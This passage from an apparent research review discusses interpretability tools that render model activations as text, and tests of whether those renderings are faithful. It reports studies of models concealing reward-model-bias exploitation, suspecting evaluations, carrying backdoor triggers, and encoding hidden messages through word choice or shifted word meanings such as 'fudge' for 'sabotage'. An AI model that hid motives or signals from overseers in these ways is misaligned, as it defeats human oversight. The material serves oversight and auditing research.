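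NLAs named much of this hidden content. But because nearly every rendering also contradicted the surrounding text somewhere, Blank and colleagues put "low confidence on the trustworthiness of the unverifiable claims". This is a reasonable default, although a verbalizer could be more accurate about some kinds of claims than others. The benchmark also has the problem that Li and colleagues found. Its developers had inferred many of the intermediate steps from the prompts, and a language model that read only the prompts did well on it.

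One way to rule out the transcript as the source is to keep it the same and change the activation. The forum post *Models are blind outside the J-space* describes an experiment in which the transcript was always neutral, but the experimenter sometimes added a vector for a concept, such as France, to the activation. When the concept was only a minor part of the activation, the NLA named it 46% of the time, and it never did so when nothing had been added. The NLA still wrote about France after being told that the vector for France meant "ocean". In this setting, a mention was strong evidence that the concept was there, but the lack of a mention was weak evidence of absence, because the NLA missed the concept more than half the time. The experiment also tested single concepts, which are much simpler than claims about why a model did something.

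### Did the hint cause the answer?

Denamganaï tested a claim of that harder kind. Qwen answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter, first without a hint and then with one in the prompt, such as a professor's opinion or a hidden grading function. In one example, the correct answer was A, but Qwen chose B without a hint. It switched to D when the professor favoured D, so the hint caused that answer. When the professor favoured B, the hint made no difference because Qwen had already chosen B without it.

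The judge had to decide whether the hint drove the answer or the answer was the model's own. The transcripts look alike either way, and the judge never saw the run without the hint, which would have distinguished the two cases.

A judge that knows the subject can score well without learning anything about Qwen. The hints that changed an answer always pointed to a wrong option, while the others pointed to Qwen's own choice, which was usually right. A judge that said the hint had changed the answer whenever the hinted option was wrong would score 0.82 on the questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark. Denamganaï therefore also scored the judge on only the cases where the hinted option was wrong, and weighted them so that this shortcut scores exactly 0.5.

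On those cases, the judge gained nothing from the renderings. The best result for any method that read renderings was 8%, on a smaller set where Qwen's own answer was also wrong. All these renderings came from the token just before the answer letter. None of the 465 renderings for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint. They described the question, its topic and the moment of answering. Activation oracles and the logit lens didn't help either, with gains of at most 5%.

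The activation did contain information about the hint's effect. Given one case where the hint had changed Qwen's answer and one where it hadn't, a probe ranked the first higher 73% of the time on MMLU and 72% on a second benchmark. For Gemma, the figures were 87% and 76%. Denamganaï tried nine token positions and chose the one where the probe worked best for Qwen, so luck may have raised Qwen's figures slightly. Denamganaï reused that position for Gemma, so this doesn't apply to Gemma's figures.

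Elsewhere, at the last token of the hint itself, renderings did repeat the hint's content, whether or not the hint later changed the answer. A reader could learn from them that the model had read the hint, but the transcript already shows that. Denamganaï also cites an audit by Jai Sood, who concluded that NLAs can put an influence into words but don't indicate whether it changed the outcome.

The probe can't replace a verbalizer here, because it needed labelled examples for the exact question, and an auditor often doesn't know what to ask. The experiment also covers only one kind of claim, in two fairly small models that answered without written reasoning. But it is one of the few tests where the truth was known and the transcript didn't reveal it, and the renderings left out the information a reader needed to determine it.

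### Suspecting a test without saying so

Rerunning a model cannot show whether it suspected a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked at whether the renderings mention testing more often when the model should be more suspicious. For each transcript, they rendered 50 random tokens from the model's responses. A language model grader then checked the renderings for signs that the model knew it was being tested, and flagged the transcript if it found even one. Two of the researchers graded 186 renderings by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

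They made three comparisons with Opus 4.6:

- **Tests and real use.** The renderings flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, the model never voiced any suspicion. Among 50 transcripts of real coding work, the renderings flagged two, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.
- **Changes to the activations.** The researchers calculated the difference between the model's activations on a prompt that announced a test and on a matched prompt that didn't. Adding this difference while the model worked increased the mentions of testing on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it reduced them.
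- **More realistic prompts.** Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look like ordinary requests. Mentions of testing fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

The second comparison is the most informative because it kept the prompts the same, so it shows that the verbalizer was not just reacting to an artificial-looking prompt. But it doesn't show that the model believed it was in a test. The added vector came from prompts about testing, so the renderings may only show that this topic was present in the activations, much as they did for France.

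The percentages also depend on how many tokens the researchers sampled. If a verbalizer falsely mentioned a test in one rendering out of 1,000, and the errors were independent, 50 renderings would flag about 5% of transcripts by mistake (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). A rate of 20% does not mean that the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call their 50-token rule arbitrary and recommend using the results only to compare evaluations or conditions.

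The measure can also miss suspicion that the model states openly. In a test of whether Opus would blackmail an engineer, suspicion appeared more often in the model's responses than in the renderings. The renderings covered only fifty tokens of a long response, but suspicion was missing even from renderings of tokens right next to where the model had written it.

### From a rendering to faulty training data

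An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one conversation it switched to Russian. The renderings had referred to Russian long before the switch, even before the user mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian after Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "vodka" with "champagne". In five such conversations, each with a different language, the renderings kept mentioning the language the model would later use and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

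These references appeared before any plausible clue, so the researchers suspected a fault in the training data. They thought someone might have translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. They searched the data and found examples of this.

Anyone with access to the training data can see the faulty examples, so the discovery doesn't depend on the renderings being accurate. The renderings gave the researchers a reason to look for them. An activation oracle would probably have been less useful, since the researchers would have needed to think of the right question first. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also give more weight to an unprompted mention of Russian than to a "yes" from an oracle, because an oracle asked about Russian can guess from the question.

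### Finding a hidden motive

The auditing game also had a known answer. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about a fictional Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases of reward models, the models that grade answers during training. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught Haiku to act on 47 of these biases and to hide why. An auditing agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, won if it showed that Haiku knew it was exploiting documented biases.

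Anthropic reports that agents with an NLA won 12% to 15% of audits without access to the training data. Agents with only other interpretability tools won less than 3%. In a typical win, the agent got Haiku to add chocolate to a recipe and then found renderings that described this as a known reward-model bias.

The benefit depended on the setup. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the idea that connected them. NLAs also didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that agents found. When agents could search only the first-stage training data, which included the fictional study, the search worked well and the NLA added nothing. Denamganaï also cites AuditBench, a set of 56 models with planted behaviours, on which tools that only question a model did better than tools that read its activations, including activation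 oracles.

The win doesn't show that the renderings were accurate translations, either. The verbalizer started as a copy of the altered Haiku, so its weights contained knowledge of the fictional study even though the NLA's training data never mentioned it. It might have decoded chocolate from the activation and added the link to reward models from its own weights. This hardly matters to an auditor, because either way the knowledge came from the altered model's weights and led to the right explanation. But a reader can't tell from the rendering alone whether Haiku's activations represented the study while it wrote the recipe.

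### Why a single claim still needs a test

An unreliable translation can still be a good source of hypotheses, because a false lead wastes only the time spent checking it.

Comparisons between groups of renderings can also be right even when many individual claims are wrong. Suppose a model suspects a test in 10% of ordinary evaluation transcripts and 2% of more realistic ones. The verbalizer reports every real suspicion, but also reports one in 5% of the transcripts where there is none.

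| Prompts | Real suspicion | Flagged by renderings | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10% | 10% + 0.05 × 90% = 14.5% | 69% |
| Realistic | 2% | 2% + 0.05 × 98% = 6.9% | 29% |

The renderings correctly show that realistic prompts arouse less suspicion, because false reports are about equally common in both groups. But 71% of the flags on realistic prompts are wrong, and a reader can't tell from the text which ones. To judge a single conversation, a reader needs evidence from outside the rendering, such as the hint-free run that showed why Qwen had answered D.

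## Does the receiving model act the same on the text as on the original?

A substitution test checks a rendering by its effect on the model that uses the message. The receiving model gets the rendering, or a message rebuilt from it, in place of the original, and researchers compare what it does in the two cases. Liu and colleagues checked decompilers this way, by running the original and the decompiled function on the same inputs. Text has replaced vectors without loss when the message was a few simple facts, but activations rebuilt from text have done much worse.

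### Running the test

The test has four steps:

1. Run the sender and save its message just before it enters the receiver.
2. Prepare the replacement, which is either the rendering itself or a vector that a reconstructor makes from it.
3. Run the receiver with the original and again with the replacement.
4. Compare the outputs, and repeat with many messages.

When a model uses its own activation, the receiver is the rest of that model.

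In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, Zhang and Emu (2026) list what must stay fixed: the receiver's own context, its weights, the prompt template, the way it picks words, and all later computation. No other path between the two agents may change.

The timing of a message also affects how the receiving model acts, so a perfect translation that arrived late would look like a bad one. In *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026) studied models that write an answer by repeatedly revising the whole text. In one task, the first agent knows which of ten slots to look up and the second has the table of codes, so the first must send the slot before the second can find the code and send it back. The first agent was always right when there were messages at both points, but was right 10.8% of the time when there was a single exchange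 at the end.

Both kinds of replacement can change the receiving model's behavior even when the translation is accurate. Putting text in the prompt changes the format of the input as well as its content. Rebuilding a vector from the text keeps the format, but any difference in behavior may then come from the reconstructor rather than the translation.

### Comparing the outputs

To compare the receiver's next-token probabilities in the two runs, P and Q, Zhang and Emu use the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

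D_JS(P, Q) = ½ D_KL(P ‖ M) + ½ D_KL(Q ‖ M), where M = (P + Q)/2.

Suppose the receiver answers "yes" with probability 0.9 after the original and 0.7 after the text. Their average, M, gives "yes" a probability of 0.8. The two Kullback–Leibler terms are then 0.037 and 0.028, and the divergence is about 0.032 nats. The maximum is ln 2 ≈ 0.69, reached when the two distributions don't overlap. The divergence therefore stays finite even if the text removes all doubt, whereas the belief criterion of Andreas and colleagues can become infinite.

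After the first token, the two runs may produce different words, which makes their later probabilities hard to compare because they depend on different preceding text. Zhang and Emu therefore also feed both runs the same continuation and compare the probabilities of each token in it. They repeat identical runs to measure how much divergence comes from numerical noise alone.

The size of a change in the model's probabilities doesn't reliably show whether it matters for the task. In Zhang and Emu's experiments, some messages changed the first token's probabilities a lot without improving accuracy, while on competition mathematics accuracy rose even in runs where those probabilities barely changed. A tester should also compare answers question by question, because two runs can each be right on 90% of questions and still disagree on 20% of them.

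### Would a wrong message have done as well?

If the receiver ignores its messages, it will act the same whatever the translation says, so every translation will pass. The test therefore needs controls in which the receiver gets no message, a random message, or a genuine message from another task. The last control is the most informative because the message has the right format but the wrong content.

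Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, ran these controls on systems in which one agent passes its cache to another. The cache holds the intermediate results a model stores for every token it has read. The sender read four invented facts, such as "invyqqz keeps signal word zevrlel". The receiver saw only a question asking which of four names went with a given word, so a guess would be right 25% of the time. The table gives the share of correct answers for three systems with Qwen3-8B as the receiver.

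| What the receiver got | LatentMAS | C2C | KVComm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sender's cache | 100% | 23% | 32% |
| A cache from another example | 11% | 23% | 23% |
| The facts as text | 100% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

With LatentMAS, the receiver did equally well with text and with the cache. With the wrong cache it did worse than guessing, because it answered from the wrong facts. Text that states the facts would therefore pass a substitution test here, at least on accuracy. The same text would fail for C2C, which converts one model's cache for use by a different model. The text is true and the receiver uses it, but the cache gave the receiver no information it could use. A substitution test measures a message's effect on the receiver, which can reflect much less than what the sender put in.

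The results were different on ordinary benchmarks, where the receiver can solve the problem alone. On grade-school mathematics, Qwen3-8B was right 93.68% of the time whether it received the LatentMAS cache for the question or the cache for a different question. A translation with entirely wrong content could therefore have passed the test. The random control would have hidden this. Random caches brought accuracy close to zero because they broke the receiver, so the drop doesn't show whether the receiver had been using the content.

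A study with too small a sample can miss a real difference. Cheng and colleagues therefore used an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a difference larger than a limit set in advance. They set the limit at 2.8 percentage points, the gain that LatentMAS's developers had reported. All seven comparisons on Qwen models passed. On Mistral-Nemo-12B they also found no significant difference, but after correcting for multiple tests they could not rule out one of 2.8 points.

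The margin for a translation has to be much smaller than the drop in the receiver's score caused by a wrong message. If a message from another task lowers the receiver's score by only 2 points, a translation with none of the right content can pass under a margin of 2.8.

A small average change can also hide larger effects that cancel out. Zhang and Emu found that LatentMAS messages lowered the accuracy of the smaller Qwen3-4B on grade-school mathematics by 1 point. Messages from other problems lowered it by 6.17 points, so the right content recovered 5.17 points. A tester who saw only the 1-point drop might conclude that the messages had almost no effect.

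Gazzaev and colleagues, whose senders compress a state into four vectors of 128 numbers each, changed one fact at a time. When they changed the sender's fact in a small model, the receiver changed its answer in 89.4% of cases and gave the answer that fitted the new fact in 72.9%. On science questions, the receiver was right 72.6% of the time without a message, 80.8% with the right message and 46.8% with a message from another question. The researchers point out that it is possible to learn that the vectors carry content without translating them. The same method could test a single claim in a rendering. If the text reads as a request for slot 7, replacing the message with one made for slot 3 should lead the receiver to the code in slot 3.

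### Written plans in place of vectors

Interlat, the system in which a planner sends its activations to an actor, allows a more direct comparison between vectors and text. Du and colleagues tested it on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, and replaced the planner's message in several ways. The table shows the percentage of tasks the actor completed in each of the benchmark's two sets, "seen" and "unseen".

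| What the actor got | Qwen2.5-7B, seen | Qwen2.5-7B, unseen | Llama 3.1 8B, seen | Llama 3.1 8B, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The planner's vectors | 70.5 | 65.4 | 70.7 | 70.9 |
| The written plan | 64.3 | 62.4 | 62.9 | 60.8 |
| No message | 62.1 | 62.2 | 63.6 | 58.4 |
| Vectors from another task | 61.4 | 61.9 | 65.0 | 63.4 |
| Random vectors with similar statistics | 65.7 | 64.9 | 60.7 | 64.9 |

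Vectors from another task did worse than the right ones in every column, so the actors used some of the content. The evidence is weakest for Qwen on unseen tasks, where random vectors came within half a point of the real ones. Du and colleagues had also trained the actor to respond differently to matching and mismatched messages, so the control shows that this training worked but not that an actor would use such content without it. Without that part of the training, success on seen tasks fell to 58.8%, below the score with no message.

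Replacing the planner's activations with the written plan they accompanied lowered Llama's completion rate on unseen tasks by 10 points. Much of this gap may come from the actor having trained on vectors, rather than from information that the vectors hold and the words don't. A Llama model trained on written plans instead completed 69.4% of seen and 70.8% of unseen tasks, almost as many as the actor with vectors.

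Success rates also don't capture differences in behaviour. Qwen took an average of 9.4 steps to finish a seen task with vectors and 8.8 with the written plan. Du and colleagues describe the longer runs as more exploratory.

Compressing the message to eight vectors kept about half of its benefit on seen tasks, of which Qwen completed 66.4%. Qwen completed 60.5% of unseen tasks, slightly fewer than with no message, though the difference is within the spread between runs. An eight-vector message may contain little for a translator to preserve on unseen tasks.

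In November 2026, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, compared text with vectors again, this time in LatentMAS and with the agents' roles and prompts held constant. Averaged over seven benchmarks, the results were:

| Messages between agents | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 80.6% | 83.0% |
| None | 79.2% | 81.6% |
| Vectors | 72.9% | 64.2% |

On one coding benchmark, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 81.7% with no message to 29.9% with vectors, often because its output was not valid code. Much of the damage for that model came from the step that converts an outgoing activation into a form the model can take as input. When Yang and colleagues removed this step, performance largely recovered. A text that made the receiver act as it did on the vectors would have had to reproduce this damage, even though the damage was not part of the message's meaning.

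In all these comparisons, the text came from the sending agent or the experimenters, not from a verbalizer translating the vectors. The comparisons show how far text can replace a vector, but not whether a particular translation can. Experiments that put translated activations back into a model come closer to testing that.

### Rebuilding activations from descriptions

The research group EleutherAI tried to replace part of a model with English. It used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation into a few active components, called latents, from a fixed list. For the model Gemma 2 9b, the list had about 131,000 latents, of which around 50 were active at a time. Each latent had an English description of what activates it. A second language model read a passage and a description and predicted whether that latent was active at the passage's last token. The researchers could then rebuild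 the activation from these predictions, patch it into Gemma and see what Gemma predicted next.

EleutherAI reports that replacing the autoencoder's own calculation with predictions from text "almost completely destroys" the model's performance. The second model recognized inactive latents about 90% of the time. With 131,000 latents, the 10% error rate means about 13,000 were switched on by mistake, compared with 50 that were really active. EleutherAI estimates that producing coherent text would require an accuracy of at least 99.9%. The predicted strengths of latents were also nearly useless, correlating at only 0.1 to 0.2 with the true strengths.

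The group then made the task easier by asking only about latents that were active and supplying their true strengths. The second model still recognized only 28% to 58% of them, depending on the method. When it missed some of the strongest, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between Gemma's original and new predictions could exceed 10 nats. At 10 nats, tokens sampled from the original predictions are, on geometric average, e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times less likely under the new ones.

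Some of the loss comes from the step that rebuilds the activations, not from putting them into English. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds activations imperfectly even when it has the exact numbers, and EleutherAI cites a finding that inserting one into GPT-4 reduced performance as much as training the model with 90% less computing power. A fair test therefore compares the results from a text with the best results the rebuilding step can produce without text.

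These descriptions were fixed for each component rather than written for a single activation. An NLA might therefore do better, but a high FVE alone would not show that it does.

### Editing a rendering

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLA renderings to change a model's behaviour in two ways, and the difference matters for substitution. Both start from the couplet experiment, in which they edited a rendering from Claude Opus 4.6, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" and related words such as "habit" to "house". They then rebuilt an activation from both the original and the edited text.

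In steering, they add the difference Δ between the two rebuilt activations to the model's real activation h:

h′ = h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖,

where α sets the strength. In direct patching, they throw h away and put the activation rebuilt from the edited text in its place, scaled to the length of h.

Suppose that h is (1, 2), where the first number is the planned rhyme (1 for "rabbit", −1 for "mouse") and the second is something the rendering leaves out. The reconstructor returns (1, 0) for the original text and (−1, 0) for the edited one, so Δ is (−2, 0). Steering at a strength that adds exactly Δ gives (−1, 2), which changes the rhyme and keeps the second number. Direct patching gives about (−2.2, 0), which loses the second number. Steering can therefore succeed with a rendering that omits most of the activation, and only direct patching relies on the text for the whole message.

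Steering worked about half the time on Opus 4.6. When the steering was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but some lines came out garbled. Direct patching did not change what Opus wrote, but it worked consistently on Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained on the layer where earlier research had located the rhyme planning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that on Opus the plan may matter most at another layer, it may be spread over several tokens, or the reconstruction may not preserve it well enough.

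The failure on Opus also affects how to interpret a success. If an activation rebuilt from "mouse" leaves the rhyme unchanged, one rebuilt from the unedited rendering would probably leave it unchanged too, whether or not the rendering was right. As with the wrong-message control, a translation's success is meaningful only at a point where a wrong translation would fail.

In another experiment, the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the renderings of one token and steered with the resulting difference vector, which produced odd answers more often than a random vector did. The edit named no particular answer, so it can't have worked just by making one word more likely, as "mouse" might have. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence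 that the rendering captured the model's belief about the reward. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* offers a weaker reading, in which the vector carries the content of the edit and the model reacts as it would to a prompt in which even numbers are penalized. Steering can't distinguish between these two readings. The setting was also fragile, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not reproduce the behaviour through Anthropic's public interface.

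### What a clean record proves

Suppose a rendering method gets through 3,000 substitution tests on randomly chosen messages, and the receiver takes the same action every time. If the true rate of divergence is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If the receiving model acts the same on the text as on the original in all 3,000 trials, the tester can rule out a divergence rate of 0.1% or more with 95% confidence, because a rate that high would have produced at least one divergence with a probability of more than 95%. One divergence among the 3,000 would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

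A 0.1% bound on the divergence rate is weak for a system that sends many messages. At a million messages a day, it allows up to 1,000 divergences. A tester needs about three million trials to have a 95% chance of catching a fault that affects one message in a million, and with 3,000 trials the chance is 0.3%.

The trials also have to be independent. If the 3,000 messages are 100 tokens from each of 30 conversations, and a fault tends to affect a whole conversation, the effective sample size is closer to 30 than to 3,000, and the bound is about 10%.

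Errors add up when several translations follow one another. If each of ten steps preserves the meaning 99% of the time and errors are independent, all ten do so 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90.4% of the time. In the worst case, where no two errors ever affect the same message, the figure is 90%, so independence matters little for a chain this short. For 100 steps, the figure is 37% if errors are independent and zero in the worst case. These calculations assume that each step achieves 99% on the messages it receives in the chain, but a step tested on clean inputs may do worse on the slightly distorted output of the step before it.

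For one step, it takes 299 trials without a divergence to show with 95% confidence that the receiving model acts the same on the text as on the original at least 99% of the time. Having 95% confidence that this holds for all ten steps together takes about 528 such trials per step, because each step's result has its own chance of being wrong.

These figures apply only to messages like the ones tested. If every kind of message is at most k times as common in use as it was in the test, the bound grows by a factor of k. A fault might appear only when a message mentions a certain company. It could affect one test message in 100,000, but one message in ten after that company becomes a customer. Then k is 10,000, and a bound of 0.1% grows past 100%, so it guarantees nothing. The tests of the decompiled grid function had the same weakness, since the function passed all ten but none of them reached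 the last band.

Random testing can miss a fault that someone triggers on purpose. For example, a sender with a planted backdoor might include a signal in its messages that makes the receiver insert a security hole, and the verbalizer might leave that signal out. If the signal occurs in one ordinary message in a billion, three million random trials have a 0.3% chance of including it, but someone who knows the trigger can produce it every time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise a related worry that a model with a backdoor may be unable to put the trigger into words even when other tools can detect it. Testers can search for bad cases instead of sampling at random, as fuzzers do, but a failed search gives no bound on how often bad cases occur.

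### The receiver may understand what the reader doesn't

Even if the receiving model acts exactly the same on the text as on the original vector, a person reading the text may not learn what the message means. Suppose two agents have settled on a plan in earlier messages, and the next message is translated as "Proceed as agreed". The receiver acts as it would have on the original because it has the plan in its context, but a person without that context learns only that there is some agreement.

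A verbalizer and a receiver that share a private code could pass every substitution test even if the text is false in ordinary English. This risk is greatest when the verbalizer's own reconstructor turns the text back into a vector. An independent model that reads the text directly is a better check, but false text can also lead it to act correctly, as "few" did in the game with the three shapes.

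Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that standard NLA training makes renderings better for predicting what a model will do but also adds details that the context doesn't support. In Anthropic's NLAs, by contrast, the rate of false claims had stayed flat.

Checking whether people understand a rendering requires a separate test with people or stand-ins for them. They could read the text without the receiver's context and predict what the receiver will do, both in the current situation and after a change to it. "Proceed as agreed" would pass the substitution test because the receiver has the context to act on it, but would fail this test because the readers don't.

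## Which guarantees become possible when the message is designed to be checked?

Developers who can choose how agents communicate, or how a model is trained, can get guarantees that no translator of existing messages offers, since a translator has to work with whatever the model produced. These guarantees cover only content that someone picked in advance. The designs below are ordered roughly from the strongest guarantee to the weakest.

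### Sending only the text

The simplest design has no translation step. The sender writes its message in English, and the receiver gets only that text. Because the readable text is the message itself, the two can't differ, and a substitution test would compare identical inputs.

If agents can communicate only through text that an overseer can read, then everything that passes from sender to receiver is in that text. This guarantee holds for every message without any testing, as long as the agents have no other connection. A shared cache or memory file would break it, and so could the timing of the messages. The guarantee covers only what the agents send. An agent may write "The login page is finished" while its activations contain a plan for a security hole that the message doesn't mention.

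The main drawback of sending text instead of vectors is speed. A model needs one pass through its layers for each token it writes, so a 200-token plan takes 200 passes, while an eight-vector message takes about eight. Present systems may lose little quality by using text. In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, agents that exchanged text did better than agents that exchanged vectors.

A reader who sees every word can still miss information. Suppose a message has 20 places where the sender could use either of two equally good words, such as "big" and "large". Those choices can encode 20 bits, enough to pick one of about a million prearranged instructions, and the text would look normal. Words can also drift from their usual sense. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that OpenAI's o3 model consistently used "fudge"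 to mean "sabotage" in its written reasoning.

One remedy is to have an unrelated model paraphrase every message before delivery. As with renderings, paraphrasing removes codes that depend on exact wording but not codes based on meaning, and it adds a translation step with its own errors. Another remedy is to change how the agents learn to communicate. Denamganaï points to Off-Belief Learning, which has no equivalent in NLA training. It trains agents to use signals only with their grounded meaning, so that partners they have not trained with can understand them.

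Even honest agents can misunderstand each other in plain English. Schoenegger and colleagues give the example of one agent telling another to "flag high-risk cases". If the sender means any case that raises concern and the receiver looks only for severe cases, real threats go unflagged while both agents behave as if they were following the same policy.

### Forms with fixed fields

Developers can reduce this ambiguity by replacing free text with structured fields. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026), on agent communication protocols, describes messages whose fields have units, lists of permitted values, stable identifiers and time stamps with time zones. A program can then check a field's meaning as well as its format.

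Suppose a hospital's planning agent orders a drug by filling in the drug's identifier, the dose in milligrams, the time and one of eight permitted reasons. The checker can reject a drug that isn't on the hospital's list or a dose above the limit for that drug. If the checker and its rules are right, every message it accepts is guaranteed to name a listed drug and a dose within that drug's limit. The checker can't tell whether the agent entered 5 mg by mistake instead of 4 mg, or whether the stated reason is the agent's real one.

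A form also limits how much a sender can hide. If its four fields allow 8, 4, 2 and 16 values, there are 1,024 possible messages, so no code can put more than 10 bits into one message. A hundred messages could still carry 1,000 bits, and adding one free-text field would remove the limit.

Kirsch defines such a format, called a language, as a set of programs, a finite list of named fields with their permitted values, and a rule that assigns each program its behaviour. The only requirement is that the language's meaning can be defined, so a notation for molecules qualifies but free English doesn't. Once a translation has dropped a field, no later step can answer a question about that field.

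The definition also has to match the software that implements it. Kirsch states this as an assumption and tests it by comparing the software with independently built versions.

### Moving between forms and English

People who oversee the agents may prefer sentences to forms. A fixed template can turn the entries "door 3", "locked" and "0.9" into "Door 3 is locked, with probability 0.9." An engineer can check once that different forms always produce different sentences, which means that a reader can recover the exact form from any sentence.

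Checking a translation in the opposite direction, from free English to a formal statement, is much harder. A language model can produce the formal statement, and a proof checker can compare it with another one, but no formal method checks that the model translated the English correctly. The EconCSLib project leaves this same check to people and language models. A developer who wants a guarantee should therefore generate the English from the form, although the English can then include only information that the form has a field for.

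### Testing whether two agents use a word alike

Schoenegger and colleagues propose a compromise between forms and free text, in which agents keep ordinary words but base important decisions only on words that have passed a test. They took the idea for the test from Quine's thought experiment about a linguist who observes when speakers assent to or dissent from a word. Both agents see the same events and say whether a word applies, and a public record stores their answers so that others can recompute the result.

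Let k be the number of events on which both agents gave a definite answer, and p̂ the share of those on which they contradicted each other. The word passes if an upper estimate of the true rate,

u = [p̂ + z²/2k + z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/k + z²/4k²)] / (1 + z²/k),

is no higher than a chosen limit. For 95% confidence, z is 1.645. The agents must also give definite answers often enough for the comparison to be informative. If they never contradict each other, the formula reduces to u = z²/(k + z²), and a word needs 52 such events to pass at a limit of 5%.

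Schoenegger and colleagues state as a theorem that a certified word's true contradiction rate is within the limit with at least the chosen confidence. But they use the Wilson bound, which is an approximation. A word with a true rate just above 5% would pass 52 events without a contradiction about 0.95⁵² ≈ 6.9% of the time, slightly more often than the 5% the theorem allows. The exact method requires 59 events rather than 52. The theorem also assumes that the agents answer honestly, that the tested events resemble those in actual use, and that neither agent has changed since the test.

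The guarantee limits the vocabulary agents can use. Schoenegger and colleagues trained two versions of a small Qwen model to moderate content with six words. Only "benign" and "sensitive" passed the test, while "harmful", "misleading", "spam" and "escalate" failed. Restricting the agents to the two certified words cut disagreement from 5.3% to 2.6%. The second figure is very uncertain because two words and 50 events allow at most 100 comparisons, so it corresponds to one or two contradictions. In simulations where the agents' meanings were random, the test correctly certified no words in 95 of 100 runs.

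Certification doesn't extend to combinations of words. Two agents might agree on "high" and on "risk" but not on "high-risk". Agents that agree with each other may also use a word differently from people. For example, both could call the same fraudulent message "benign". A developer could test for that by having people answer in place of one agent.

### Training a model to keep chosen facts readable

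Restricting messages does nothing for the activations that a model uses itself. Dingeto tried to make these easier to check by changing the model's training, in a method called RECAP. During training, small linear classifiers called heads read an activation h and try to predict chosen facts y about the text. The model and the heads learn together to reduce

L = L_LM + w · L_heads(h, y),

where L_LM is the ordinary loss for predicting text, L_heads is the heads' error and w sets how much that error counts. Since the heads' error depends on the activation, training changes the model so that the chosen facts stay easy to read. Dingeto then discards the heads and tests the activations with newly trained probes, in case the model and its heads had adapted to each other.

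In the sandbox of template stories, the new probes read the chosen facts perfectly in all five runs. Newly trained verbalizers also got them right almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. In the story about Mia, the rendering now correctly placed her in the forest with a compass, but it also had her later finding an acorn instead of the bead in the story. The ending comes after the saved activation, so no training could make it readable there. Of 800 claims about such later events, 706 were still false.

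The results were weaker on Pythia-160M, the small model trained on ordinary text. Each chosen fact was whether a certain word had appeared in the recent text, and the main test used 64 such words.

| Measure on the chosen words | Ordinary training | RECAP |
|---|---|---|
| Share of words stated by the verbalizer that were true | 0.06 | 0.44–0.46 |
| Share of words present in the text that it stated | 0.07 | 0.29 |
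| Probe's score for separating true claims from false ones (AUC) | 0.82 | 0.96 |

The last measure is the chance that the probe ranks a random true claim above a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5. The verbalizer got more than half of its words wrong even though the activation contained the information. A larger reconstructor and a direct reward for truth didn't fix this. The probe is therefore the more reliable way to read the activation, and a developer could use it to check the claims the verbalizer generates. The probe also kept working when Dingeto optimized false text against the reconstruction score.

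This is a measurement on samples, not a proof, and it applies only to the chosen words. On words the heads had not trained on, the probe did no better with RECAP (0.66) than without it (0.70). The heads also need correct answers to learn from. Researchers can get these for words by checking the text, but for a model's secret plans they have them only when they planted the plan themselves.

With 64 target words, RECAP worsened text prediction by about 0.01 nats per token, too little to distinguish from chance. With 512, it worsened prediction by 0.14 to 0.20 nats, which raises the model's perplexity, a standard measure of its uncertainty about the next token, by 15% to 22%. When the 512 words were rare, an early version of the heads did well by always predicting "absent", and the activations became no easier to read. Dingeto fixed this by giving present and absent words equal weight.

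A developer also has to keep using the heads as training continues. When Dingeto continued training without them, most of the gain disappeared within 250 steps. Using them at every tenth step preserved much of it.

A readable fact may also have no effect on what the model does. Dingeto found that altering the activation at the point where the heads read it barely changed the model's behaviour. Probes could confirm that "password" appeared in the text while the model's decision about the password depended on something else.

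Bazzani and Mossing's reward for true claims requires fewer resources because it changes only the verbalizer. It raised the accuracy of claims that the context could confirm, but the verbalizer became less likely to mention concepts the researchers had injected into the activations. A verbalizer that learns to avoid claims that could be refuted may also leave out some useful ones.

### Training plans to be put into words

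Barker and Leonetti (2026), in *Translating Latent State World Model Representations into Natural Language*, applied a similar idea to plans. They built on Dreamer, an agent that learns a model of its surroundings and plans by simulating what would happen there. Each simulated step is a vector. Their system, Somniloquy, translates a series of these vectors into English before the agent acts.

The translator learns from correct descriptions, which come from a narrator, a program with fixed rules. During training, the agent acts in a simulator that records the true position of every object, and the narrator turns these records into sentences. The translator learns to produce the same sentences from the agent's vectors. Its error is also added to the training loss of the agent's world model:

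L = L_world + β · L_translation,

with β set to 10. The vectors therefore adapt to make translation easier.

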